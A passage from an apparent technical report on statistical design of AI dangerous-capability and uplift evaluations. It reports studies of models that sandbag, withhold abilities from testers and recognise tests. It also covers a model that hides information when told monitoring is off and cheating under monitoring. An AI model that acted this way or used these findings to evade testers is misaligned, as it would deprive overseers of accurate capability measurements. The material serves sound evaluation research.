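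*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, ICML 2025) also used password-locked models to evaluate elicitation techniques, but the researchers knew that something was hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (concealed their true ability in a test), and another team of three or four people had to identify those two.

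The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a real, smaller model, so its mistakes looked natural. Prompting misled the team further, because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts.

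In a second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration exposed Cedar as a sandbagger. Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. Changing the indentation to two spaces restored its performance. The team ran out of time before training any model on those exercises, but a later analysis found that a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tasks did not help against selective sandbagging like Oak's, and training the models to stop refusing did not recover any of the lost performance in either sandbagger.

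One demonstration also raised a harmless model's score on science questions by 10 points, so a higher score does not prove that a capability had been hidden. This matters less to an evaluator with a negative result, who mainly needs to know whether the capability was easy to elicit.

Capabilities can also be harder to elicit than they were from these models. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report software vulnerabilities that a weaker overseer could find and to withhold the hard ones, which the overseer would miss. They then trained the model to keep withholding them under questioning and after further training. The table gives the percentage of the hard vulnerabilities that each model reported.

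| Elicitation method | Original model | Password-locked | Finke and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| One worked example in the prompt | 81.0 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 75.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Ten rounds of questioning by another model | 76.5 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| Training on unrelated chat | 32.0 | 31.4 | 3.3 |
| Training on chat in pirate English | 29.4 | 41.8 | 2.6 |
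| Two training steps on a weaker model's answers | 23.5 | 61.4 | 7.8 |

The plain request covered 51 pieces of code, with three answers each. If those 153 answers were independent trials, zero correct reports would give a 95 percent upper bound of 1.9 percent on how often the model reports the vulnerability when asked. But the model named the right vulnerability in its private reasoning about as often as the original model did, so the bound would badly understate what the model could do.

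The column for the original model is a useful positive control. Training cut its score from 71 percent to between 24 and 32 percent, so these methods partly destroyed the ability they were supposed to uncover. An evaluator who fine-tuned only the suspect model and saw a low score could not tell whether training had damaged the ability or the model was still withholding it.

Finke and colleagues knew most of the elicitation methods when they trained their model, and they don't claim that it would resist stronger ones. After 512 steps of training on unrelated chat, eight times the amount in the table, the model reported 40 percent of the hard vulnerabilities. A developer wouldn't normally train a model to resist its own testers, so the results are better evidence about which methods can fail than about how often real models hide abilities.

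If a model succeeds at the task after fine-tuning, it has the capability. This doesn't refute the claim that novices can't elicit it, because novices can't fine-tune a model through a chat window. But the claim then depends on the model withholding the capability from the public as consistently as it did from the testers, and on nobody publishing a prompt that unlocks it. A small fine-tuning experiment on the same task is therefore worth running alongside the human trials.

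### Models that recognise a test

To withhold an ability only during tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and the most advanced did well above chance. Four open-source models had AUROC scores between 0.78 and 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

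*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reported lower scores for open models. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added only about 0.07. Testing a small model is therefore a poor way to predict whether a large commercial one will notice it is being tested.

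A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do worse on it. It could even help more if it decides that a capture-the-flag exercise is only a game. Most of the evidence that recognition changes behaviour concerns misconduct. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it.

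*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that behave well only when they suspect oversight. None of 13 open-weight reasoning models did so reliably, so the researchers instructed some models to hide a goal. In one test, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant that secretly cared only about sales. When a memo in the prompt said that monitoring was off, the model withheld unwelcome facts from the customer in only 11 percent of runs. It often disclosed them because it suspected a trap. After fine-tuning on invented documents that made the memo credible, it withheld the facts in 90 percent of runs.

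A negative result after this kind of fine-tuning does not show that nothing is hidden, as Haroen and colleagues acknowledge. The training can also change more than the model's belief about oversight. In one set of coding tasks, it raised cheating under active monitoring from 3 to 32 percent. The most useful finding for an evaluator is that telling a suspicious model that nobody is watching may have very little effect.

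A model is somewhat less likely to recognise a test when the testers are human, because a novice's spelling mistakes and false starts look more like real use than a standard benchmark does. An evaluator can check this by giving the model a mixture of testers' transcripts and ordinary ones and asking it to pick out the tests. If it can, the next step is to find out whether recognising a test changes the results, by comparing an exercise labelled as a competition with the same exercise presented as an ordinary request. This exercise needs to be easier than the main one, so that a fair share of testers can solve it, because the comparison would be uninformative if nobody solved either version.

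### Time, money and effort

An experiment can also miss a capability because it stops too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post from March 2026, describes tests with the security company Irregular in which AI agents had much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

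AISI's follow-up post *More compute, more capability* gives a case in which repetition would have been useless. One simulated network attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand runs capped at 10 million tokens would presumably all have failed, and the usual formula would then have given a very low upper bound on the success rate.

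A larger token budget helps on some tasks but not others. Increasing it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent, but on a set of health questions every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It is developing "minimum informative budgets", which involve raising the limit until the model stops solving harder tasks.

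The testers' budget should match what the class can get. Money is a weak barrier here, since AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. In the running example, the relevant limits are those of the chat product. If testers use free accounts limited to a few dozen messages, but a real attacker would pay for a subscription, the testers have less access to the model than the class does. Prices also fall, so a claim that depends on cost should include a date.

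An evaluator can check the testers' time limit in much the same way, by recording when each success occurs in the control exercise. If all the successes come in the first five hours of an eight-hour limit, the limit is probably long enough for exercises of that difficulty. If many come in the last hour, the limit is probably preventing others, and it would prevent even more in a harder exercise.

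Lack of effort can be either kind of fault. If 30 percent of testers give up partway through, and they are as able as the rest, the evaluator can compensate by recruiting 3,289 people. But if the flag takes seven hours to find and the payment gives nobody a reason to work past the fourth hour, recruiting more people won't help. The evaluator can use chat logs to identify testers who stopped typing, but not those who kept typing without much thought.

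To measure motivation, the evaluator can vary the prize at random in the control exercise. Suppose 40 of 100 testers succeed when the prize is $100 and 60 of another 100 succeed when it is $1,000. The testers offered $100 were clearly not doing their best work. Those offered $1,000 may not have been either, and some attackers would work for weeks to get the result, so the evaluator should keep raising the prize until the success rate levels off or the money runs out. If the money runs out first, the written claim should include the largest prize tested.

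## When testers sometimes succeed without the model

The running example allows web search, so some novices may find the flag without the model's help. Suppose one in twenty can. The zero-event plan with 2,302 testers would then produce about 115 events even if the model contributed nothing. If only one in a thousand could, a useless model would still fail the plan nine times in ten.

When testers sometimes succeed without the model, the evaluator can't claim that the class fails. The evaluator can still claim that the uplift, which is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it, is no more than a stated margin, δ.

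### The comparison group

To measure uplift, the evaluator assigns each tester at random to a group with the model or a group without it, and keeps everything else the same. If testers chose for themselves, people who were already good with chatbots would probably pick the model, and the evaluator would mistake their skill for uplift. With random assignment, the testers in the two groups differ only by chance, and the evaluator can account for that in the analysis.

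The evaluator also has to decide what the comparison group may use. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described studies that allowed only basic web search, and others that provided human experts or different software. Limiting a group to the internet without AI is getting harder because search engines now include AI answers. An evaluator who blocks these answers measures uplift over a version of the web that fewer and fewer people use.

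Some evaluators compare the new model with one that attackers can already get. This measures how much the release adds to the existing danger, but it can't show that either model is harmless. In Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, for example, all 20 people had to rely solely on their assigned model. The company calls the study "not statistically significant", yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial couldn't measure that uplift because nobody worked without a model.

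### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two groups have the same success rate and checks whether the data contradict this. In a small study, they rarely do. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 5 to 20 percent, and an evaluator tests 20 people in each group. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, would find a significant difference only 21 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference" about a model that quadruples success.

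Gupta and colleagues cite an early RAND Corporation study that compared the biological attack plans of 15 teams, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The study found no significant difference in the plans' viability (p = 0.64), but with so few teams, only a very large effect could have been significant.

Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof, as in the rule Schmidt recommended for drug side effects. Medical researchers use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than an agreed margin. In an uplift study, the evaluator assumes that uplift is at least δ and accepts the claim that it is smaller only if the upper confidence bound is below δ. A small study usually fails this test because its upper bound is high.

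Requiring a minimum effect before declaring uplift doesn't achieve the same thing. Gupta and colleagues, who studied 527 non-experts for Amazon, declared material uplift only if a difference was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the measure's range, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. The model met this standard for radiological weapons but not for the other three types. The rule guards against wrongly concluding that a model helps, but each added condition also makes it easier to conclude that there is "no material uplift". An observed improvement of 0.9 points on the eleven-point scale would not count as material uplift, even if the confidence interval reached 2 points.

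### How many people it takes

Let *p* be the success rate without the model and *n* the number of people in each group. If the model makes no difference, the observed difference varies around zero with a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a one-sided error of 5 percent, the upper bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the observed difference. This multiplier is z_α. In one experiment in ten, chance alone puts the observed difference more than 1.282 standard errors above zero, and this second multiplier is z_β. To pass a useless model in the other nine, the evaluator needs δ to be at least 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

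*n* = (z_α + z_β)² · 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

With a baseline of 5 percent and a margin of five percentage points, each group needs 326 people (8.564 × 0.095 / 0.0025, rounded up). If 16 people in the group without the model succeed, the results support the claim as long as no more than 22 people in the group with the model succeed.

The 5 percent error is the chance of passing a model whose uplift is exactly δ, so the power to detect that uplift is 95 percent. Textbooks use "power" for the chance of passing a model with no uplift, which is 90 percent here.

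| Uplift to exclude | Baseline 1% | Baseline 5% | Baseline 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 68 per group | 326 | 1,097 |
| 1 percentage point | 1,696 | 8,136 | 27,405 |
| 0.1 percentage points | about 170,000 | about 814,000 | about 2.7 million |

The formula is unreliable for the smallest entry, because 68 people with a 1 percent baseline would produce fewer than one success on average. An evaluator who expects so few successes should use an exact method or a simulation.

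Ruling out a rise of one in a thousand in the success rate takes 2,302 people if nobody succeeds unaided, but about 1.6 million across two groups if 5 percent do. With that 5 percent baseline, each group of 814,000 would have about 40,700 successes, and chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 280. An uplift of one in a thousand would add 814 successes. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed, whereas halving *p\** in a zero-event plan only doubles it.

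The evaluator needs fewer people if the exercise is harder. If only one person in a thousand succeeds unaided, ruling out a rise of the same size takes about 17,100 people per group. But when almost everyone fails, the evaluator can't see whether the model helped people complete most of the exercise.

The margin should come from the same calculation of tolerable harm as *p\**, applied to additional successes. At 5,000 attempts a year, a margin of five percentage points allows up to 250 more successes than without the model, whereas the tolerable number of events in the earlier example was 0.1. Affordable trials can therefore rule out large uplifts, but not the small ones that matter when each success is a catastrophe.

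Some researchers express uplift as a ratio instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such a forecast gives an evaluator some basis for setting a margin, though it is only a judgement. Ratios also leave out the baseline. A fivefold rise adds four successes per thousand people if the baseline is one in a thousand, but 264 if it is 6.6 percent.

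### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most informative uplift study so far took place in a laboratory near Boston between June and August 2025. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research organisation, reported it in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

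Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the science. The primary endpoint, which the team registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended, but before learning who was in which group.

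Four of the 77 people with models reached the endpoint (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they had not planned. It estimates that model access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated probability that models help at all on a typical task is 85.5 percent.

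### What the trial excludes

These intervals are hard to reconcile with a threefold or larger uplift, but they are consistent with a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as much as the data can support.

The team designed the trial to detect an improvement, so it had no non-inferiority margin, but a reader can apply one. The simplest formula gives a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 4.9 percentage points on the uplift. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 5.4. With a margin of five points, the choice of formula would determine whether the claim passes, so an evaluator should name the formula in the plan. The bound is this low partly because the model group happened to do slightly worse than the group without the model.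 If the model were useless, a trial with this size and baseline would have only about a 35 percent chance of excluding an uplift of five points.

The result was weak mainly because the trial was planned around a baseline of 18.8 percent, nearly three times the 6.6 percent observed. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) had predicted 12 percent in a survey. At the observed baseline, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12 percent. Errors this large are also a reason to recruit a comparison group. An evaluator who tested only the model group and compared its 5.2 percent with the predicted 12 percent would have concluded that models make novices much worse.

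Participants with models made somewhat more partial progress. At growing cells, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of participants without models, and more participants with models completed 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. This does not contradict the primary result, but people who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had sixteen.

The result also depends on models that are now old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right DNA fragments. Only 12 of them assembled the DNA correctly, which suggested that the hard part was the lab work itself. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their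 last attempt, so as many as 41 percent (12 of 29) of those who could have succeeded did. Bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

The laboratory result also doesn't carry over to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly warned that studies have to restrict testers to one route to an attack, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

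### Mistakes that hide uplift

Careless work can make a non-inferiority trial more likely to succeed, because anything that makes the two groups more alike reduces the measured uplift. In a trial that aims to show an improvement, carelessness usually has the opposite effect.

Testers in the comparison group can cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in a drug trial can't easily obtain the drug, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. If the true uplift is five percentage points and a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses the model, the measured uplift falls to four points on average. With 326 people per group, this raises the chance of wrongly passing the model from 5 to about 12 percent. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

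Dropouts have a similar effect. Hong and colleagues counted as failures 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the gap in the cell-growing task was 17 percentage points, compared with 13.5 among everyone. Excluding dropouts can bias the comparison, because the people who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other. An evaluator can require the upper bound to be below the margin in both analyses.

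Testers' expectations are harder to control, because testers know whether they have a model. People without one may give up sooner, which would exaggerate the uplift, though prizes reduce this problem. People with a model may trust its bad advice.

### Cost, delay and changing baselines

The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a post for METR by one of its organisers. That is about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 652 participants would cost about $8 million at the same average. The real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. The organiser said that skilled staff, especially people who can run such an operation, are a tighter constraint than money.

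Time is a bigger problem for release decisions, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants in the model group got access to new models from the three companies as they came out, including GPT-5 in August. They all got access at the same time, so the comparison between groups remained fair, but the result applies to a changing collection of models.

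The baseline also changes over time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that the same people might perform differently six months later because they had grown more used to language models. If each study uses the AI tools then available as the comparison, each new model may show only a small uplift over the last one while the total uplift rises year after year. The interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. An evaluator can guard against it by keeping a group without any AI, or by using an older model as a fixed reference and reporting absolute success rates in every group.

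The post for METR proposes running large trials of several models about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release. Adding a model to a trial takes relatively little extra preparation, but each model needs its own group of testers if the evaluator wants to make a separate claim about it. Reflection AI reported in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

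If trials run twice a year, some models will be in use for months before anyone has measured their uplift. According to the post, this is acceptable only if the developer can still tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten safeguards after release, so it would have to wait for the trial to finish before publishing the weights.

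## Stopping early, retesting after a repair, and testing several tasks

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator chooses a plan, carries it out and accepts the result. In practice, the money may run out, a tester may find the flag on the third day, or the developer may patch the model and ask for another try. Some departures from the plan are harmless, but others make a dangerous model much more likely to pass.

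### What to fix before the first trial

Before testing begins, the plan should state *p\**, the detection power, the number of trials, the number of events allowed, the scoring rule, the grounds for excluding a tester and what happens after an event. After an event, the evaluator can abandon the claim, continue to a larger total chosen in advance, or let the developer repair the model and start a new round.

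According to Kaur, early drug approvals relied on the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide led to the requirement for powered, pre-registered trials. To register a plan without revealing the exercise in advance, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the document (a short code that anyone can later check against the full text) and release the plan itself after the trials.

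Rules for excluding participants need especially careful wording, and the US rules for child-resistant packaging, in the eCFR, are a good model. In the test with older adults, a tester who has tested too many people in one age group must drop the last ones tested, and so can't choose whom to leave out. Anyone who can't open the package in five minutes tries two ordinary containers, and the tester replaces those who can't open and close both. One industry commenter wanted to exclude elderly people who couldn't open the child-resistant package itself. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) points out that every package would then get a perfect score. An evaluator makes the same mistake by deciding that anyone who finds the flag is too skilled to be a novice.

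An evaluator can legitimately exclude a successful tester who turns out to have taken a security course, but should check the other testers too. If 5 percent of the 2,302 testers are ineligible and the evaluator investigates only those who succeed, about 115 of the failures come from people outside the class. The chance of passing a model at *p\** then rises from 10 to 11 percent.

### Which departures matter

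The table shows how often a model with an event rate of exactly one in a thousand would pass if the evaluator's plan required 2,302 trials with no events.

| What the evaluator does | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 10% |
| Stops at the first event and rejects the claim | 10% |
| After one event, extends the run to 3,889 trials and allows one | 15% |
| Does the same, then extends to 5,321 after a second event | 18% |
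| Finds an excuse to exclude half of the successful testers | 32% |
| Completes the 2,302 trials and tolerates one event | 33% |

Stopping at the first event is harmless because the claim fails whatever happens in later trials. It also saves money. At a rate of one in a thousand, the experiment would end after about 900 trials on average. But the stopping point gives a poor estimate of the rate, since an event in the tenth trial doesn't mean that one person in ten can succeed.

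An evaluator can also stop early if no tester has succeeded, but the claim must then be weaker. After 1,500 trials without a success, the 90 percent upper bound on the success rate is 1.5 in 1,000. This bound holds even if the evaluator watched the results and chose when to stop, because a run of 1,500 trials without a success still requires all 1,500 testers to fail.

Extending the run after an event lowers the test's detection power. A plan that allows one event in 3,889 trials has 90 percent detection power, but only if the model can't also pass by having no events in the first 2,302. If the evaluator runs the shorter test and extends it after an event, a model at exactly *p\** has two ways to pass. It passes the original test 10 percent of the time, and it passes the extended test a further 5 percent of the time, by having one event in the first 2,302 trials and none in the next 1,587.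 An evaluator who kept extending without limit would eventually pass this model.

### Testing again after a repair

Suppose the developer repairs the safeguard after each event and repeats the 2,302-trial test. If the repairs do nothing and the rate stays at *p\**, each round has a 10 percent chance of passing the model. The chance that the model passes at least once is 27 percent in three rounds (1 − 0.9³) and 65 percent in ten. The drug industry calls this "testing into compliance". An article in BioPharm International describes manufacturers who tested a batch repeatedly until one sample fell within the permitted range.

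A developer could object that a repaired model is a new model, and that other new models don't face a stricter test. The 27 percent does overstate the danger if the repairs work, but the test has to establish whether they do. A patch that only blocks the successful tester's prompts may leave the rate almost unchanged.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99 percent confidence, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed, the engineers had to fix the fault, and one proposal was to then repeat exactly the same test. This gives no credit for earlier successes, which seems cautious, but it also ignores the failure, and an early failure may be a sign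 of poor workmanship or an overcomplicated system.

Their alternative counts all the tests so far, including the failure. Using a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, they require 6,635 tests in total if there has been one failure. Software that fails on the first test therefore needs 6,634 more without a failure. If it fails on the 1,000th, it needs 5,635 more, and if it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs 2,033 more.

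In the running example, this rule requires totals of about 3,889 trials after one event and 5,321 after two. If the repairs do nothing, the chance of passing within three rounds is about 18 percent, the same as for an evaluator who keeps extending the run. This is lower than 27 percent but still above the planned 10 percent. The rule also counts trials of the old version toward the new version's total, so after an event in the 2,000th trial, the repaired model would need only 1,889 more. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that they don't account for repairs that introduce new faults. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in unexpected places, so an evaluator who uses their rule should still require at least 2,302 clean trials of each new version.

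To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 10 percent, the evaluator can divide it among the rounds, for example by allowing 5 percent in the first round and halving the allowance each time. The first three rounds then need 2,995, 3,688 and 4,380 clean trials, and the total chance stays below 10 percent however many rounds follow. If the plan limits the developer to three rounds, the evaluator can instead require 3,365 clean trials in each.

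Each round needs new testers, because earlier testers have practised. It also needs a new exercise of equal difficulty, because the developer may have fixed the model's answers to the old one without affecting the capability. A limit on rounds is useful even with a stricter power requirement, because it forces the developer to try something other than another patch. After the last allowed round, the developer could withdraw the claim or restrict access to the model. The published result should include every round, so that readers can distinguish a pass on the first attempt from a pass on the third.

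Earlier trials can count towards a claim about a changed model only if the change can't make elicitation easier. New weights, a new system prompt, more tools or a higher message limit could all make it easier, so the count restarts from zero. The earlier trials are more likely to still count if the only change is an extra filter. Even then, a refusal may lead a tester to try a different approach that works, so the developer has to argue that the filter doesn't make elicitation easier.

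### Testing in stages

A sequential plan allows for extensions from the start. The evaluator tests one group at a time, and rules written in advance determine whether the model passes, fails or goes on to the next group. The packaging test has worked this way since the mid-1990s. It previously always used 200 children, but now tests up to four panels of 50. The eCFR lists these limits for the number of children who open the package in the first five minutes, counted across all panels so far.

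| Children tested | Pass | Test 50 more | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 | 11–18 | 19 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 | 19–25 | 26 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 | – | 31 or more |

If seven of the first 50 children open a package, the result is inconclusive and a second panel follows. The package would then pass with three more openings, for a total of ten, and fail with twelve more, for a total of 19. It must also meet separate limits for the full ten minutes.

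Testing in stages reduces the amount of testing most when the result is clear. Judged only by the five-minute limits, a package that 5 percent of children can open passes after the first panel 76 percent of the time, and one that 30 percent can open fails at that point 92 percent of the time. A package that exactly 15 percent can open needs about 150 children on average and passes about as often as it would with a single panel of 200.

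The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1994) proposed a staged test for adults too, with up to four panels of 100. A package would pass at any of the first three stages only if a 98 percent confidence interval for the share of adults able to use it lay entirely above 90 percent. Manufacturers objected to the extra testing, and the final rule kept a single panel of 100, of whom at least 90 must succeed. A package that exactly 90 percent of adults can use has a 58 percent chance of passing this single-panel test.

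To build a staged plan, the evaluator chooses the group sizes and the limits, then adds up the probabilities of every way a model at *p\** could pass. If the sum exceeds 10 percent, the evaluator has to change the limits or group sizes. For example, the evaluator could start with 2,995 testers, pass the model if none succeeds and fail it if two or more do. If exactly one succeeds, the evaluator tests another 1,096 people and passes the model only if they all fail. At a rate of one in a thousand, the model has a 5 percent chance of passing after the first group and a 5 percent chance of needing the second group and then passing, for a total of 10 percent.

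A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes this staged plan 94 percent of the time, the same as with a fixed plan that allows one event in 3,889 trials. If the evaluator stops as soon as a second event makes failure certain, the staged plan uses an average of about 3,200 testers and the fixed plan about 3,800. Even with staging, no valid plan with 90 percent power can pass a model at this threshold in fewer than 2,302 trials.

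### Tasks with many steps

Some dangerous tasks take many steps, such as an AI agent renting a server, copying itself there and earning money to keep running. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators sometimes divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. If every attempt fails, they have to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed if it tries many times.

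According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the effect of extra attempts depends on how much progress a failure erases. Let *p* be the chance of passing each of *k* milestones, and let *B* be the number of attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about *Bp*^*k* when the risk is small. If it keeps all its progress, the chance is about (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!, which grows much faster with *B*.

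Their example comes from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which the Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra models each failed ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8 percent at every milestone. At that rate, the probability of passing all four in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. If the agent must start again after a failure, *B* attempts give it *B* − 3 points at which to begin such a run, so its chance of finishing stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. But if the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing stays below 1 percent for only 10 attempts.

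The paper also derives the least evidence that any valid method needs when the risk is rare. If every attempt fails, the evaluator needs about

ln(1/α) × (*B*/ε)^(1/*k*)

attempts to show that an agent which always starts again has at most a probability ε of finishing, with an error rate of α. For an agent that keeps its progress, the number is about ln(1/α) × *B* / (*k*! × ε)^(1/*k*). With four milestones, a million attempts by the agent, an ε of 1 in 10,000 and an α of 2.5 percent, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failed attempts if the agent starts again and 16 million if it doesn't.

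Many real tasks are in between, with checkpoints that save some progress. The evaluator should concentrate the attempts on the stretches between checkpoints that the agent is still unlikely to complete, and divide them about equally among the milestones in those stretches. Stretches that the agent would almost certainly complete need almost no attempts. The evaluator has to choose the stretches and the number of attempts before seeing results, because choosing either one afterward invalidates the error rate.

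These savings come from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the measured rate at each milestone remains an upper limit whatever has happened before. People don't fit this assumption well. Suppose one novice in a hundred can do all four steps and everyone else can do none. Each milestone then has a success rate of 1 percent, and multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 100 million, but the true rate for the whole task is 1 in 100. Agents can also break the assumption by learning from failures or finding a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their tests don't check this assumption, and they cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), in which milestone-based estimates could understate how often agents complete a whole task.

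### Several tasks

An evaluator may want to claim that the event rate is below *p\** on every one of ten exercises. If the model has to pass all ten tests, each test can use the ordinary 2,302 trials. If the claim is false, at least one exercise has a rate of *p\** or higher. The model has at most a 10 percent chance of passing that exercise, so its chance of passing all ten is also at most 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to the packaging rules, which require a package to pass both the child test and the adult test.

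However, an acceptable model then fails more often. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes one exercise 79 percent of the time, five exercises 32 percent of the time and all ten only 10 percent of the time. Allowing up to three events in about 6,680 trials per exercise keeps the detection power at 90 percent and raises the chance of passing all ten to about 95 percent.

A report that picks out the exercises a model passed does need a correction. If the rate is *p\** on all ten, there is a 65 percent chance that the model passes at least one, and the report would then wrongly describe that exercise as safe. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false pass by the number of exercises, so each exercise is allowed 1 percent and needs 4,603 clean trials. An evaluator who drops an exercise after an event because it was "badly designed" is also picking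 out the passes, so the correction should still count the dropped exercise.

Spreading 2,302 trials over ten exercises supports a much weaker claim. If all the testers fail, the average success rate across the exercises is below 1 in 1,000, at 90 percent confidence. But each exercise had only about 230 trials, so the success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 1 in 100.

If the developer repairs the model after an event on one exercise, the evaluator should repeat all ten. The repair may have made another exercise easier, and the earlier passes came from a model the developer no longer plans to release.

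## Rates too low to test directly

With 5,000 attempts a year and a tolerance of 0.1 events, the acceptable event rate is 2 in 100,000, fifty times stricter than in the running example. Testing a threshold of 1 in 100,000 at 90 percent power takes 230,258 independent trials without an event. If each trial is one person's eight-hour day, that is about 900 years of full-time work. A hundred testers a day would need about nine years, and the model would be obsolete long before they finished.

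Automated trials can test lower rates. AISI's agent runs with 50 million tokens cost $10 each on average. At that price, 230,258 runs would cost $2.3 million, which a large developer could afford. Testing a threshold of one in ten million would cost about $230 million.

### Where clean results stop being informative

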